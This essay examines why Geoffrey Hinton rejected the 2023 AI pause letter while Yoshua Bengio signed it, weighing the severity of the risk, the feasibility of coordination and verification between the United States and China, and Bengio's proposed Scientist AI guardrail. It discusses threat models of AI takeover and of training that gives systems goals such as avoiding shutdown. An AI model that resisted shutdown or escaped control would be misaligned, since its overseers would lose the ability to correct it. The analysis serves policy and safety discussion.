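# How doubts about international coordination shape AI pioneers' remedies for AI risk

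## The pioneers, their warnings and the remedies on offer

Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist who helped create the methods behind today's artificial intelligence, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. His earlier figure was 10 per cent, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024), a Hungarian account of a Guardian report. But in the spring of 2023, Hinton did not sign a call by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, for AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He told CNN (2023) that he did not sign because people in China would carry on. Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, had similar fears and did sign.

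Hinton gave the 10 to 20 per cent range more than a year after his refusal, but the timing does not resolve the puzzle. When he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" in May 2023, he also placed himself, as Fortune (2023) reported, "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk". He thought the danger grave and still turned down the best-known remedy, largely because he thought others would not go along with it. Do scientists in his position fit their proposals to what they think others will accept, rather than to how grave they think the danger is, and is it a mistake if they do?

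### Three founders of deep learning

Deep learning means training many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. It underlies chatbots and most other current AI. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Journalists often call them the three "godfathers" of AI, as CBS News does in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

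Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. Two things had changed his mind by the spring of 2023, according to an NPR report that Connecticut Public (2023) carried. A chatbot he was testing at Google appeared to understand a joke he told it. He also came to think that machines with greater general intelligence than a person might be only five years away, when he had long thought they were 30 to 50 years away. "I have suddenly switched my views," he told MIT Technology Review, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, and he left Google to speak about the danger.

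Bengio teaches at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He is the most cited computer scientist of all time. He had voiced alarm publicly by March 2023, when he signed the call for a pause. In a September 2026 interview with AFP, published by The Straits Times as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, he said that AI is an international challenge rather like nuclear weapons, and that institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards must govern it. Hinton and Bengio, both founders of deep learning, came to treat AI as an extinction risk around 2023.

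LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now head of his own company, AMI Labs, did not come to share the other two men's alarm. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed calls to slow development. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports his argument that, outside mathematics and software, present systems mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine will appear all at once. He shares the other two men's prize and much of their expertise, so expertise alone does not settle how dangerous AI is. Because he sees no such danger, he has no reason to want a pause even if every government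 would agree to one, so feasibility hardly affects his position.

### The remedies, by how much coordination they need

In this dispute, coordination means restraint that each company or state accepts only if its rivals do too. The proposed remedies vary greatly in how much coordination they need.

More safety research is the remedy that needs the least international coordination. A single laboratory or government can pay for it, and the work may do some good whatever anybody else does. In April 2025 Hinton suggested that companies devote "like a third" of their computing power to it. For *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, CBS News asked laboratories what share they currently devote to safety, and none gave a number. Bengio took this route in 2025 when he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a trustworthy form of advanced AI. In September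 2026 Canada and Germany together awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars. No rival had to consent to either step. Competition still discourages safety research somewhat, because a company that gives a third of its chips to safety has fewer left for its next product.

Rules for companies come next. A government can impose them on firms under its jurisdiction without another government's agreement. Hinton wants something like the American Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drugs may go on sale. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give an independent authority good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports his comparison with thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. Suing its makers afterwards was no substitute for checking the drug first. Such a rule would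 not reach a foreign company that sells nothing in the country, and approval before release does not by itself govern what a company trains and uses in-house.

Limits on releasing model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, are harder to sustain. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If one capable developer publishes its weights, the others' restraint achieves much less, so the limit has to hold across every company and country able to build a comparable system. LeCun takes the opposing side here too. The Developpez.com article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* contrasts his defence of open source with the precautionary stance of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

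A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of capability gains, without a full halt. Amodei proposed one in September 2026, in three stages, and said that Anthropic would carry out the first unilaterally. He wrote that progress would still look fast, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*. The same month, Hinton told reporters "We need to slow down" after briefing members of Congress, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. Because a slowdown comes in degrees, a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead to be more cautious without anybody's agreement. Once it has lost that lead, it needs its rivals to slow down as well.

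A pause is a halt, for a set time or until conditions are met, in training more capable AI systems. The word covers two quite different policies. If the United States pauses alone, it needs no agreement from anyone, but it gives up ground to other countries and the dangerous work can continue there. In a coordinated pause every leading developer stops because the others stop, which removes the disadvantage and creates a new difficulty, namely verification, or ways for one party to check that the others are keeping their word. Hinton's remark about people in China describes an American pause. The letter he declined to sign asked for a coordinated one. (He did also say that compliance would be very hard to verify, according to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, and that doubt applies to a coordinated pause as well.)

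The most demanding remedy is a ban on building superintelligence until stated safety and consent conditions are met. It has no end date, and it fails if one sufficiently able developer ignores it, so it would have to bind every such developer until the conditions are met. It is milder than a pause in one respect, because it forbids a kind of system that its supporters think does not yet exist and lets companies keep improving narrower tools.

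### Three public statements

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories also called for several of the less demanding remedies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

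Bengio signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* announced, and the institute's staff consulted him while drafting it. Hinton did not sign. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to the worry about rivals by arguing that very few developers could train such models and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause short enough to be safe from foreign competitors would therefore end before the rules meant to replace it were ready, although the institute hoped that the pause would at least gather the political will for them.

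Two months later both men signed a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war and calls reducing it "a global priority". It specifies no measure, deadline or party who has to act. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, which also includes the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, companies that the March letter had asked to stop. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leaders from Meta, then LeCun's employer, had not signed at the time. Because the sentence is compatible with every remedy from extra research to a worldwide ban, a signature shows how seriously a person takes the danger but very little about what that person would do.

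The third text went much further. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, with Bengio and Hinton among the first signatories. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and the public firmly supports it. The institute's descriptions of what the ban would cover differ slightly. The preamble refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most cognitive tasks", a lower threshold that would bring the ban into force sooner.

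People also disagreed about what to call the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban, while Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* called it a pause. Stuart Russell, a signatory and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said it was neither a ban nor a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading, since the text includes the word "prohibition", but it explains how someone who rejected the 2023 pause might see the later proposal as different in kind. Critics, including the policy writer Dean Ball, objected that the statement gave no detail on how to carry out a moratorium. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the writer Scott Alexander and others replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details.

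Hinton declined to support a six-month halt, but two and a half years later he supported one with no end date. Bengio signed all three texts.

### Severity, feasibility and marginal influence

People arguing about these signatures often conflate three judgements. Severity is how likely and how bad a person thinks an AI catastrophe would be. Feasibility is the chance that a remedy would be adopted and kept to. Marginal influence is how much one person's advocacy changes the chance of adoption.

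Suppose an electrician lives in a block of forty flats with old wiring. Her view of the severity of the risk is that there is a one in ten chance of a serious fire in the next ten years, and that people would die in it. Rewiring the building requires a vote of the owners, most of whom dislike spending money, so she puts its feasibility at one in twenty. Her marginal influence is how much she would raise that chance by speaking at the owners' meeting. It might rise to three in twenty because the neighbours trust an electrician, or stay the same because the largest owner has already made up his mind. The rewiring is equally unlikely beforehand in both cases, but she has much more reason to speak in the first. She can also fit a smoke alarm in her own flat without a vote, just as a laboratory can pay for safety research without an international agreement.

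People can advocate a measure that they don't expect to be adopted, as Elon Musk did in 2023. He signed the March letter, and in June he said that he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause and had wanted to state his view for the record, as Fortune (2023) reported. Hinton was just as pessimistic about a pause but did not sign. Low feasibility alone therefore cannot explain a refusal to sign. The person refusing must also hold some other belief, for instance that signing would achieve nothing or would draw attention away from a remedy with better prospects. Hinton also has more influence than an ordinary signatory. In November 2026 he said that he would take a warning of an AI takeover to a group of government leaders that Friday, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

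The severity of the outcome being forecast is less clear than the example suggests. Hinton has given the same 10 to 20 per cent chance to extinction and, in the CBS News interview of April 2025, to AI taking control from humans, which people might survive. Estimates also depend on what one assumes others will do. The warning he meant to pass on came from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano likened the chance of a takeover to a coin toss if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but an overall forecast of catastrophe already includes some guess about whether anyone will adopt a remedy, so a person who grows more hopeful about coordination could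 lower their estimate without learning anything new about the technology.

It is unclear whether the remedies Hinton and Bengio have backed since 2023 were shaped by what they thought was feasible or by how severe they thought the risk was. Only the record of what they proposed and when can settle that. People also disagree about how infeasible coordination is, especially between the United States and China, and about whether an adviser who believes a remedy is necessary should discount it if governments are unlikely to adopt it, or recommend it anyway.

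## Hinton's case that rivalry rules out a pause

Hinton made his case against a pause in pieces, in interviews and at conferences between May 2023 and February 2024, often in a sentence or two. Put together, it runs roughly as follows. Advanced AI could bring a lot of money and a military advantage, so a company or country that stops building it gives up both and falls behind its rivals. Nobody can easily check whether a rival has stopped. Each company or country therefore has reason to carry on, whatever it has promised, even if all of them would be safer stopping together.

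Hinton came closest to agreeing with the signatories of the March letter at EmTech Digital, an MIT Technology Review conference, in the week he announced he had left Google. According to the transcript in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he said that for someone who takes the existential risk seriously, it "might be quite sensible" to stop developing these systems, but it was "completely naive" to think that would happen. He thought nobody could deliver the remedy the signatories had chosen, but he did not accuse them of exaggerating the danger.

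### Companies, countries and money

Some of the pressure to keep developing AI comes from companies. Hinton said at the conference that under capitalism, nobody can stop Google competing with Microsoft. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton did not think Google had done anything wrong. Hinton had told the New York Times that Google was a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and threatened Google's main business. Google then hurried to release the same kind of product.

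Competition between companies would not by itself rule out a pause. If every capable AI developer were American, Congress could make them all pause at once, and no company would fall behind another by obeying.

Hinton's case depends mostly on competition between states, because some capable developers are Chinese. He said in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* that if everybody in the United States stopped, China would "just get a big lead". Late in 2023 he told Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, that no single nation could stop AI because nations compete. He also said that autonomous weapons give a country a military advantage and that the United States was already developing them. Stopping might be sensible, he told Rothman, but it was "far too late".

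These are forecasts about politics, and Hinton told the BBC and CNN that policy was not his field. He gave CNN no evidence about what the Chinese government wanted. His standing as a scientist gives much more weight to his views on how capable AI may become than to his views on the Chinese government.

Economic gain can block a pause even where there is no rival, because a company with the whole market to itself would still lose money by waiting. In May 2023 Hinton said in an NPR report carried by Connecticut Public that if Americans gave up the research, it would go ahead in China because AI brings "such huge increases in productivity". He put more weight on economic gain on 9 February 2024, when he spoke in Toronto at a conference of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research body that he advises. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that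 he said he did not sign the letter because slowing down could not solve the problem. He said there was "too much economic gain from going fast".

Hinton cited OpenAI as evidence that money wins. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. According to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, Hinton told the Toronto audience that people had tried to slow things down in a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety", and that "profits still won". That was his own view, and the board may not have been trying to slow anything down, since its public complaint was that Altman had not been candid with it. Even on Hinton's reading, the episode is weak evidence about a coordinated pause, because the board acted alone. A rich competitor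 was ready to hire the staff and continue the work, but in a coordinated pause it would have stopped too.

### The argument as a prisoner's dilemma

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the pause "sort of a collective action problem" (Fortune, 2023). The usual model for such a problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

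Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to pause or continue. The table gives each country's score for each outcome, with the American score first and higher scores better. The scores are invented, and for now only their ranking matters.

| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China pauses, the United States scores 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing, because it gains a lead. If China continues, the United States scores 0 by pausing, because it falls behind, and 1 by continuing. Continuing is better either way, and the same is true for China. So both continue and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both paused. Hinton's "big lead" for China is the top right-hand box, where only the United States pauses. The signatories wanted the top left-hand box, where both pause.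 With these scores they could not have it, because each government would continue even if it fully expected the other to pause.

Almost everything here rests on the 4. A government has to prefer being the only one that builds advanced AI to a world in which nobody builds it. That is easy to believe of most weapons. It is much less obvious for a technology that might take control from whoever builds it. Suppose that, if either country continues, there is a 10 per cent chance that AI takes over, and that a takeover scores minus 10 for both. Continuing alone is now worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6, which is less than the 3 from a joint pause. Working out the other boxes in the same way gives this:

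| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 3, 3 | −1, 2.6 |
| United States continues | 2.6, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

Each country now does best by matching the other, pausing if the other pauses and continuing if the other continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which a pause can hold if each side is confident enough that the other is keeping to it. With these scores, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the chance of a takeover passes one in fourteen, or about 7 per cent. When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he said only that it was between 1 and 100 per cent, which includes values on both sides of that threshold. His later estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is above it.

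Governments act on their own estimates, though, not Hinton's. A president who thinks the chance of a takeover is 1 per cent values continuing alone at 3.86, and is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The strict form of the competition argument therefore holds only if governments are less worried than Hinton. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023. But he had left Google to make people more worried, and the more he worried governments, the weaker this reason for thinking a pause impossible would become.

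Verification would remain a problem even if both governments were frightened. Suppose China has promised to pause, but the United States suspects it is secretly carrying on. With the scores in the second table, the United States does better to pause only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 31 per cent. Hinton raised the difficulty of checking with CNN (2023), and he told the New York Times that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or a country is working on AI in secret. This is a better argument against a coordinated pause than his prediction that China would not stop, though he usually spent less time on it.

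The model is crude because its two players choose only once. Real governments would choose again every few months, and each could respond to cheating by restarting its own work. That threat deters cheating only if a government could still catch up after its rival had worked in secret for a few months.

An authority above both countries could also punish whoever continued, which would lower the 4 directly. Hinton told Rothman that if the United Nations "really worked", possibly something like that could stop AI. But he added that AI is so useful, in medicine for instance, that even with a powerful world government "you just aren't going to stop it."

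### Hassabis on who would monitor a pause

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also refused to sign the March letter, and his first objection was similar to Hinton's. He said the pause would have been no use because only the signatories would have stopped, and "you need the whole world to pause, including China". He also asked who would have monitored the pause.

Hassabis then claimed that a pause might do harm even if it succeeded. Hinton, who thought a pause would fail, did not make this claim in these interviews. Hassabis imagined a ten-year moratorium during which engineers went on building better chips and data centres. By the end, a talented programmer in a garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre. At present there are only a few leading developers, who all know each other, but after the moratorium, Hassabis said, the world would be "beholden to random actors".

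Ten years is twenty times as long as the halt the signatories proposed. Chips also improve in six months, but nowhere near enough to fit a data centre's computing power in a garage, so the point counts against long pauses but hardly against short ones. A long pause could also cover the largest computers, but inspectors would then have more to check, and Hassabis had already asked who the inspectors would be. He ran an AI company and had an obvious interest in carrying on. Hinton had just resigned from an AI company and made the same point about checking, which makes it harder to dismiss as a company's excuse.

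Others agreed that a partial halt was useless but drew the opposite conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, also refused to sign. He wanted governments to ban the most advanced AI development outright, and to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country refused to join. Someone who expects a voluntary pause to collapse can therefore still want a halt if they accept extreme means of enforcing it, but Hinton was not proposing an enforced halt.

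### Whether he wanted a pause at all

Hinton argued against a pause because of AI's benefits as well as because he thought a pause was infeasible. His "utterly unrealistic" remark comes from a Reuters interview of 5 May 2023, which Insurance Journal (2023) carried. The same day, in a PBS interview with Bennett and Cuevas, he said it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff". He asked viewers whether they would rather see a family doctor who had treated a few thousand patients or one who had treated a few hundred million, including many with the same rare disease. He also mentioned making better solar panels and predicting floods and earthquakes. He told the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks "in the shorter term", and that people should therefore not stop developing it.

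Hinton used these benefits to make two different arguments. He cited them in the BBC and PBS interviews as a reason why people *should not* stop, and in the conversation with Rothman and at EmTech Digital as a reason why they *will not* stop. Only the second argument is about feasibility. The first would still apply if Washington and Beijing signed a verifiable treaty, so Hinton might not have signed the letter even if he had trusted China.

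AI's benefits are not a very strong objection to the letter. During the six-month pause the signatories wanted, doctors could have kept using existing systems, and medical advances would have been delayed by half a year rather than lost. Hinton tended to address stopping AI altogether, which would mean giving up much more than the letter proposed.

His view of whether stopping was desirable also shifted from one interview to the next. He told the New York Times that scientists should not expand AI further "until they have understood whether they can control it", a remark that DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* also reported. Taken literally, that is a call for a pause. Within days he told PBS that stopping would be a big mistake. By late 2023 he thought it "not unreasonable" to say that people would be better off without AI, just as they might have been better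 off without fossil fuels. He may have been thinking of different periods, since the benefits come early and a takeover would come later, or he may not have made up his mind. He was much more consistent about feasibility, and in all this time he never suggested that a general halt was likely. Infeasibility is therefore the better explanation of his refusal, though not necessarily the whole one.

Hinton counts a politically unlikely remedy as a solution to climate change, but leaves out such a remedy when he discusses AI. He told Reuters that people should clearly stop burning carbon, but that with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do". He told Rothman that the remedy for climate change is known and painful, and that only the political will is missing. One could say the same of AI, since people could stop building it, which would be painful and which governments lack the will to do.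 Hinton's distinction is partly defensible. He told Reuters that if people stop burning carbon, things will eventually be all right, and a pause in AI would leave the original problem unsolved when it ended. This is a reason to leave out a six-month pause, but not a permanent ban.

### Cooperating against a takeover

Hinton thought rivals could reach some agreements. A few minutes after he told CNN that people in China would not stop, he said that the United States and China "should be able to get an agreement" on preventing AI from taking over. He compared a takeover to a nuclear war, in which everyone loses, and told PBS that people had collaborated to reduce the chances of a nuclear war. He said he talked about takeover rather than the other dangers of AI partly because he thought international collaboration on it was possible.

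The two positions are consistent if stopping AI and learning to control it are different problems, and in Toronto Hinton said outright that they were. He said slowing down was "not feasible" and also "not the main point". The main point was to work out how to make AI systems benevolent, so that they would not want to take over. He had told Rothman that even a government able to pass any law would not know how to require this, because nobody knows how to make AI benevolent.

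A country also has more to lose by pausing AI development than by sharing safety methods. If it pauses, it gives up medical advances, economic growth and its place in the race, and it suffers most if the other side cheats. It gives up very little by telling its rival how to keep an AI system under control. Americans would suffer too if a Chinese system escaped control, so the United States is better off when China has the method, even if China shares nothing in return. Neither side is tempted to cheat when sharing such methods, and there is hardly anything to verify. Hinton was describing this kind of cooperation when he told the New York Times that the best hope was for the world's leading scientists to work together on ways of controlling the technology.

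Sharing a method of controlling AI could sometimes help a rival in the race, because a system that reliably follows instructions is more useful as well as safer. A government might keep such a method secret for that reason.

The nuclear comparison also supports a stronger conclusion than Hinton drew from it. Washington and Moscow exchanged advice on preventing accidents, but they also signed treaties that capped their missile numbers and inspected each other's sites. If the shared danger of nuclear war was enough to produce limits on weapons, a shared danger of AI takeover might produce limits on AI. The obstacle, on Hinton's own account, is that inspectors can find missiles but might not find a training run. His distinction between stopping and cooperating therefore again depends much more on verification than on anything particular to China.

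### What he asked for instead

Throughout this period Hinton's main request was for safety research. He told PBS that developers should put "more or less equal resources" into making AI more powerful and into keeping it under control. Daniel (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* that Hinton asked for "comparable resources" on Twitter. He wanted many more creative scientists to enter the field, and he told CNN that the technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control.

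A laboratory that spends a twentieth of its budget on safety would have to cut its other work by almost half to reach an equal split between the two without new money. That would slow its development of AI, so the competition argument applies equally to this demand. Governments could avoid the difficulty by paying for the extra safety research, but then the company's own split would not change.

In Toronto he also said that the most important regulation would be to forbid companies to "open source" their largest models, meaning to release the weights. He compared this to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops. He worried that bad actors could fine-tune such a model, training it a little further on their own examples, for all sorts of harmful purposes. He said this danger was separate from AI taking over by itself, and more urgent.

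Like a pause, this rule depends on rivals complying, a difficulty that Hinton did not raise. It may burden companies less than a pause would, because a company that keeps its model to itself can still improve it and sell access. The rule mainly hurts firms that give their models away to win users from the leaders.

He was also willing to ask for international agreements on weapons. In May 2023 he suggested that a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention might be a good first step towards rules for AI in war, according to WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. That October he called on governments to commit themselves to not building battlefield robots, as Fortune (2023) reported. Yet when CNN had asked him about rules for all countries, he had given robot soldiers as an example of where agreement would be very hard, because each army wants them for use against the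 others. He still asked for that agreement but would not ask for a pause, probably because he saw nothing in robot soldiers worth keeping, whereas a pause would also have delayed benefits such as an AI family doctor with a hundred million patients.

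## Bengio's case for asking anyway and preparing for failure

Yoshua Bengio describes the race to build AI much as Hinton does, and his fears are comparable. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that companies and countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma and cut corners on safety to keep up. Wiblin recalled that Bengio had put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent in 2023. Bengio declined to update the figure, because nobody has the data to calculate one, but said that even a 1 per cent chance was unacceptable to him. Although he sees these obstacles to cooperation, he signed the March 2023 letter and has kept asking for international agreements. He is also working on a technology that might help if governments never reach them.

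### Signing with slim hopes

Bengio did not expect much from the laboratories. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post explaining why he signed the pause letter, he wrote that "even if the hope is slim, it is worth starting a discussion". At a press conference reported by Mila, he said that six months was "not going to be enough" but that "we have to start somewhere", and that more ambitious proposals would have to follow. He wanted to alert the public and get governments started on laws that take years to pass. The letter could help with both even if every laboratory ignored it, so the poor prospects of a pause gave him little reason not to sign.

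He also suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation, because less cautious firms had had an advantage since ChatGPT and a common rule would remove it. If he was right, some companies would have been more cautious as long as their rivals had to be too. He offered no evidence for this beyond his own impression.

In the post, Bengio mostly stressed the dangers of what people might do with AI, such as spreading political disinformation or concentrating power in a few hands. He wrote that it would be technically wrong to claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that long-term risks had to be weighed against their probability. So when Bengio backed the pause, he was publicly less worried about an AI takeover than Hinton was when Hinton rejected it. Bengio may also have understood the pause as a smaller request than Hinton did, since he told WNYC Studios that the signatories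 had asked to stop only the most powerful systems.

In the same post, Bengio answered the charge of futility by comparing AI with climate change. Climate campaigners have so far failed to change the world's course, he argued, but they should not give up, because every step in the right direction can reduce future damage. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because leaving coal in the ground usually helps a little even if other countries keep burning theirs, while cancelling a training run may not help at all if a rival laboratory does the same work, and may do harm if the rival is less careful.

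In June 2023, Bengio gave a better answer in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* to the worry that some countries would cheat on a treaty or refuse to sign it. He wrote that secret projects would probably have less money and fewer leading scientists, and that governments could watch for them and punish the states responsible. A treaty would therefore slow the most dangerous work even if some people evaded it. This is plausible for a small group in hiding, but much less so for a large state that openly refuses to join.

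### What he asked officials for

Hinton had given China as a reason not to ask for a pause, but in August 2023 Bengio told a working group of the American government's AI advisory committee that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China (Bengio 2023, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*). The two countries would agree on principles for managing and monitoring AI risks, and promise not to use powerful AI to attack each other or destabilise each other's government and economy. He did not say why China would agree. The G7 and other countries would join afterwards. Poorer countries would have to accept monitoring too, since computer viruses and germs cross borders, and in return they would receive some of AI's benefits.

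In December, Bengio (2023) gave the Senate's AI forum a detailed plan for regulation, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*. He proposed the same kind of drug-style approval that Hinton wants, with one difference. Developers would have to show that a potentially dangerous system is safe before fully training it, as well as before deploying it. Governments would register the largest systems and have the power to stop their development, and regulators would have an off-switch.

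This rule could stop development for longer than the letter's six-month pause would have, though Bengio did not ask the senators for another such pause. In the same statement he wrote that nobody knew how to make advanced AI reliably follow its developers' intentions. If so, no developer could yet pass the test for a really dangerous system, and governments that applied the test strictly would impose an indefinite halt.

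Bengio suggested that an international agreement could "maybe exclude non-signatories from the AI supply chain". A country that refused to sign would then have to develop AI without other countries' chips, which would make refusing less attractive. The threat is strongest against a country that cannot make good chips itself, and it weakens as that country learns to make them.

Bengio expected some people to get round the rules, and told the senators that regulation was "unlikely to shield us perfectly". So his second recommendation was to build AI that could defend people against rogue systems. Several liberal democracies would fund non-profit laboratories and share the work between them. In August he had suggested classifying the research, perhaps within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries.

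The two recommendations are in tension. If the United States invited China to talks on restraint while US allies built advanced AI in secret, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect an arms programme. Bengio warned that the defensive work must not set off a race. His main safeguard was democratic oversight of the laboratories, with the international community represented on their boards, but that would do little to reassure a government shut out of the research.

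### His replies to the sceptics

Bengio published *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024, after a year of debating these questions, often with Yann LeCun. In it he took the worry about China seriously. He believes democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and he called the contest between them "a tragic dilemma". But he wrote that China also fears the United States, and that if people lose control of a superintelligence, it won't matter which political system they prefer. He wanted both countries to fund safety research alongside their other AI work, and to collaborate where the research would not make systems more capable.

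This is close to the cooperation Hinton thought possible, but it does not show that either country would agree to slow down. Bengio also saw that leaders might carry on developing AI even if his argument was sound. If nobody has found a safe method by the time human-level AI is near, he wrote, they may worry more about a rival's supremacy than about losing control, because they know war from centuries of experience and consider an AI takeover speculative.

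Bengio said a treaty would work only if the parties had a common interest in it and could verify that everyone was complying. Avoiding extinction is a common interest, but governments will act on it only if they understand the danger. He was by then chairing an international report on the science of AI safety, with a panel of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and he hoped such work would help.

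Verification is harder, because software is easy to change and hide. But the advanced chips used for training are physical objects, and only a few companies can make them. Bengio described proposals for chips that their owners could not hide and that would run only code approved by an authority both sides had chosen. He also explained that this could fail if somebody found a way to train AI with far less computing power, or stole a finished model, which costs little to run and needs no special chips. He therefore wanted several kinds of protection at once, in case one failed.

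This is his most direct reply to Hinton's point about secret work. But the hardware he described in 2024 was still only an idea. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that there was still not enough research on verification, though he said many people working on it think it is quite feasible. For now, a government that signed a treaty could not fully check whether others were complying.

Bengio conceded to people who say it is too late that researchers may already have found most of the scientific principles needed for human-level AI. Even so, he wrote, "just reducing the probability of catastrophes would be a win". That is a good reply to someone who wants to give up on regulation altogether, but it does not show that Hinton, who wanted regulation, was wrong to think one particular measure was hopeless.

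### Scientist AI

In his main technical project, Bengio is trying to build a capable AI system with no goals of its own. He launched LawZero in June 2025 to pursue this, with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*.

Companies first train most chatbots to imitate human writing and then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio thinks both steps can give a system goals nobody chose, such as avoiding shutdown. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without acting on the world. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

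In the design he described to Wiblin, developers would label most of the training text as things somebody has said, and a much smaller part, such as checked mathematical proofs, as fact. If the system read many claims that the Earth is flat, it would have to explain why people make them, and the explanation that best fits everything else it has read is that they are mistaken. A user could then ask how likely it is that the Earth is flat, rather than what a person would say.

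The Scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks it if that chance is too high. Bengio hopes to later build a safe agent from the Scientist AI by using it to predict which actions would achieve a goal without causing harm.

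In July 2026 his team published a mathematical argument that training such a predictor is extremely unlikely to give it hidden goals. The central condition is that training never rewards the system for the effects its answers have on the world, so it has no incentive to manipulate anyone. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the result rests on assumptions that experiments have yet to test and does not cover deliberate misuse. The result also does not cover the more capable agents that developers might build on top of the predictor, which are what companies most want to sell.

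### How far it would help without an agreement

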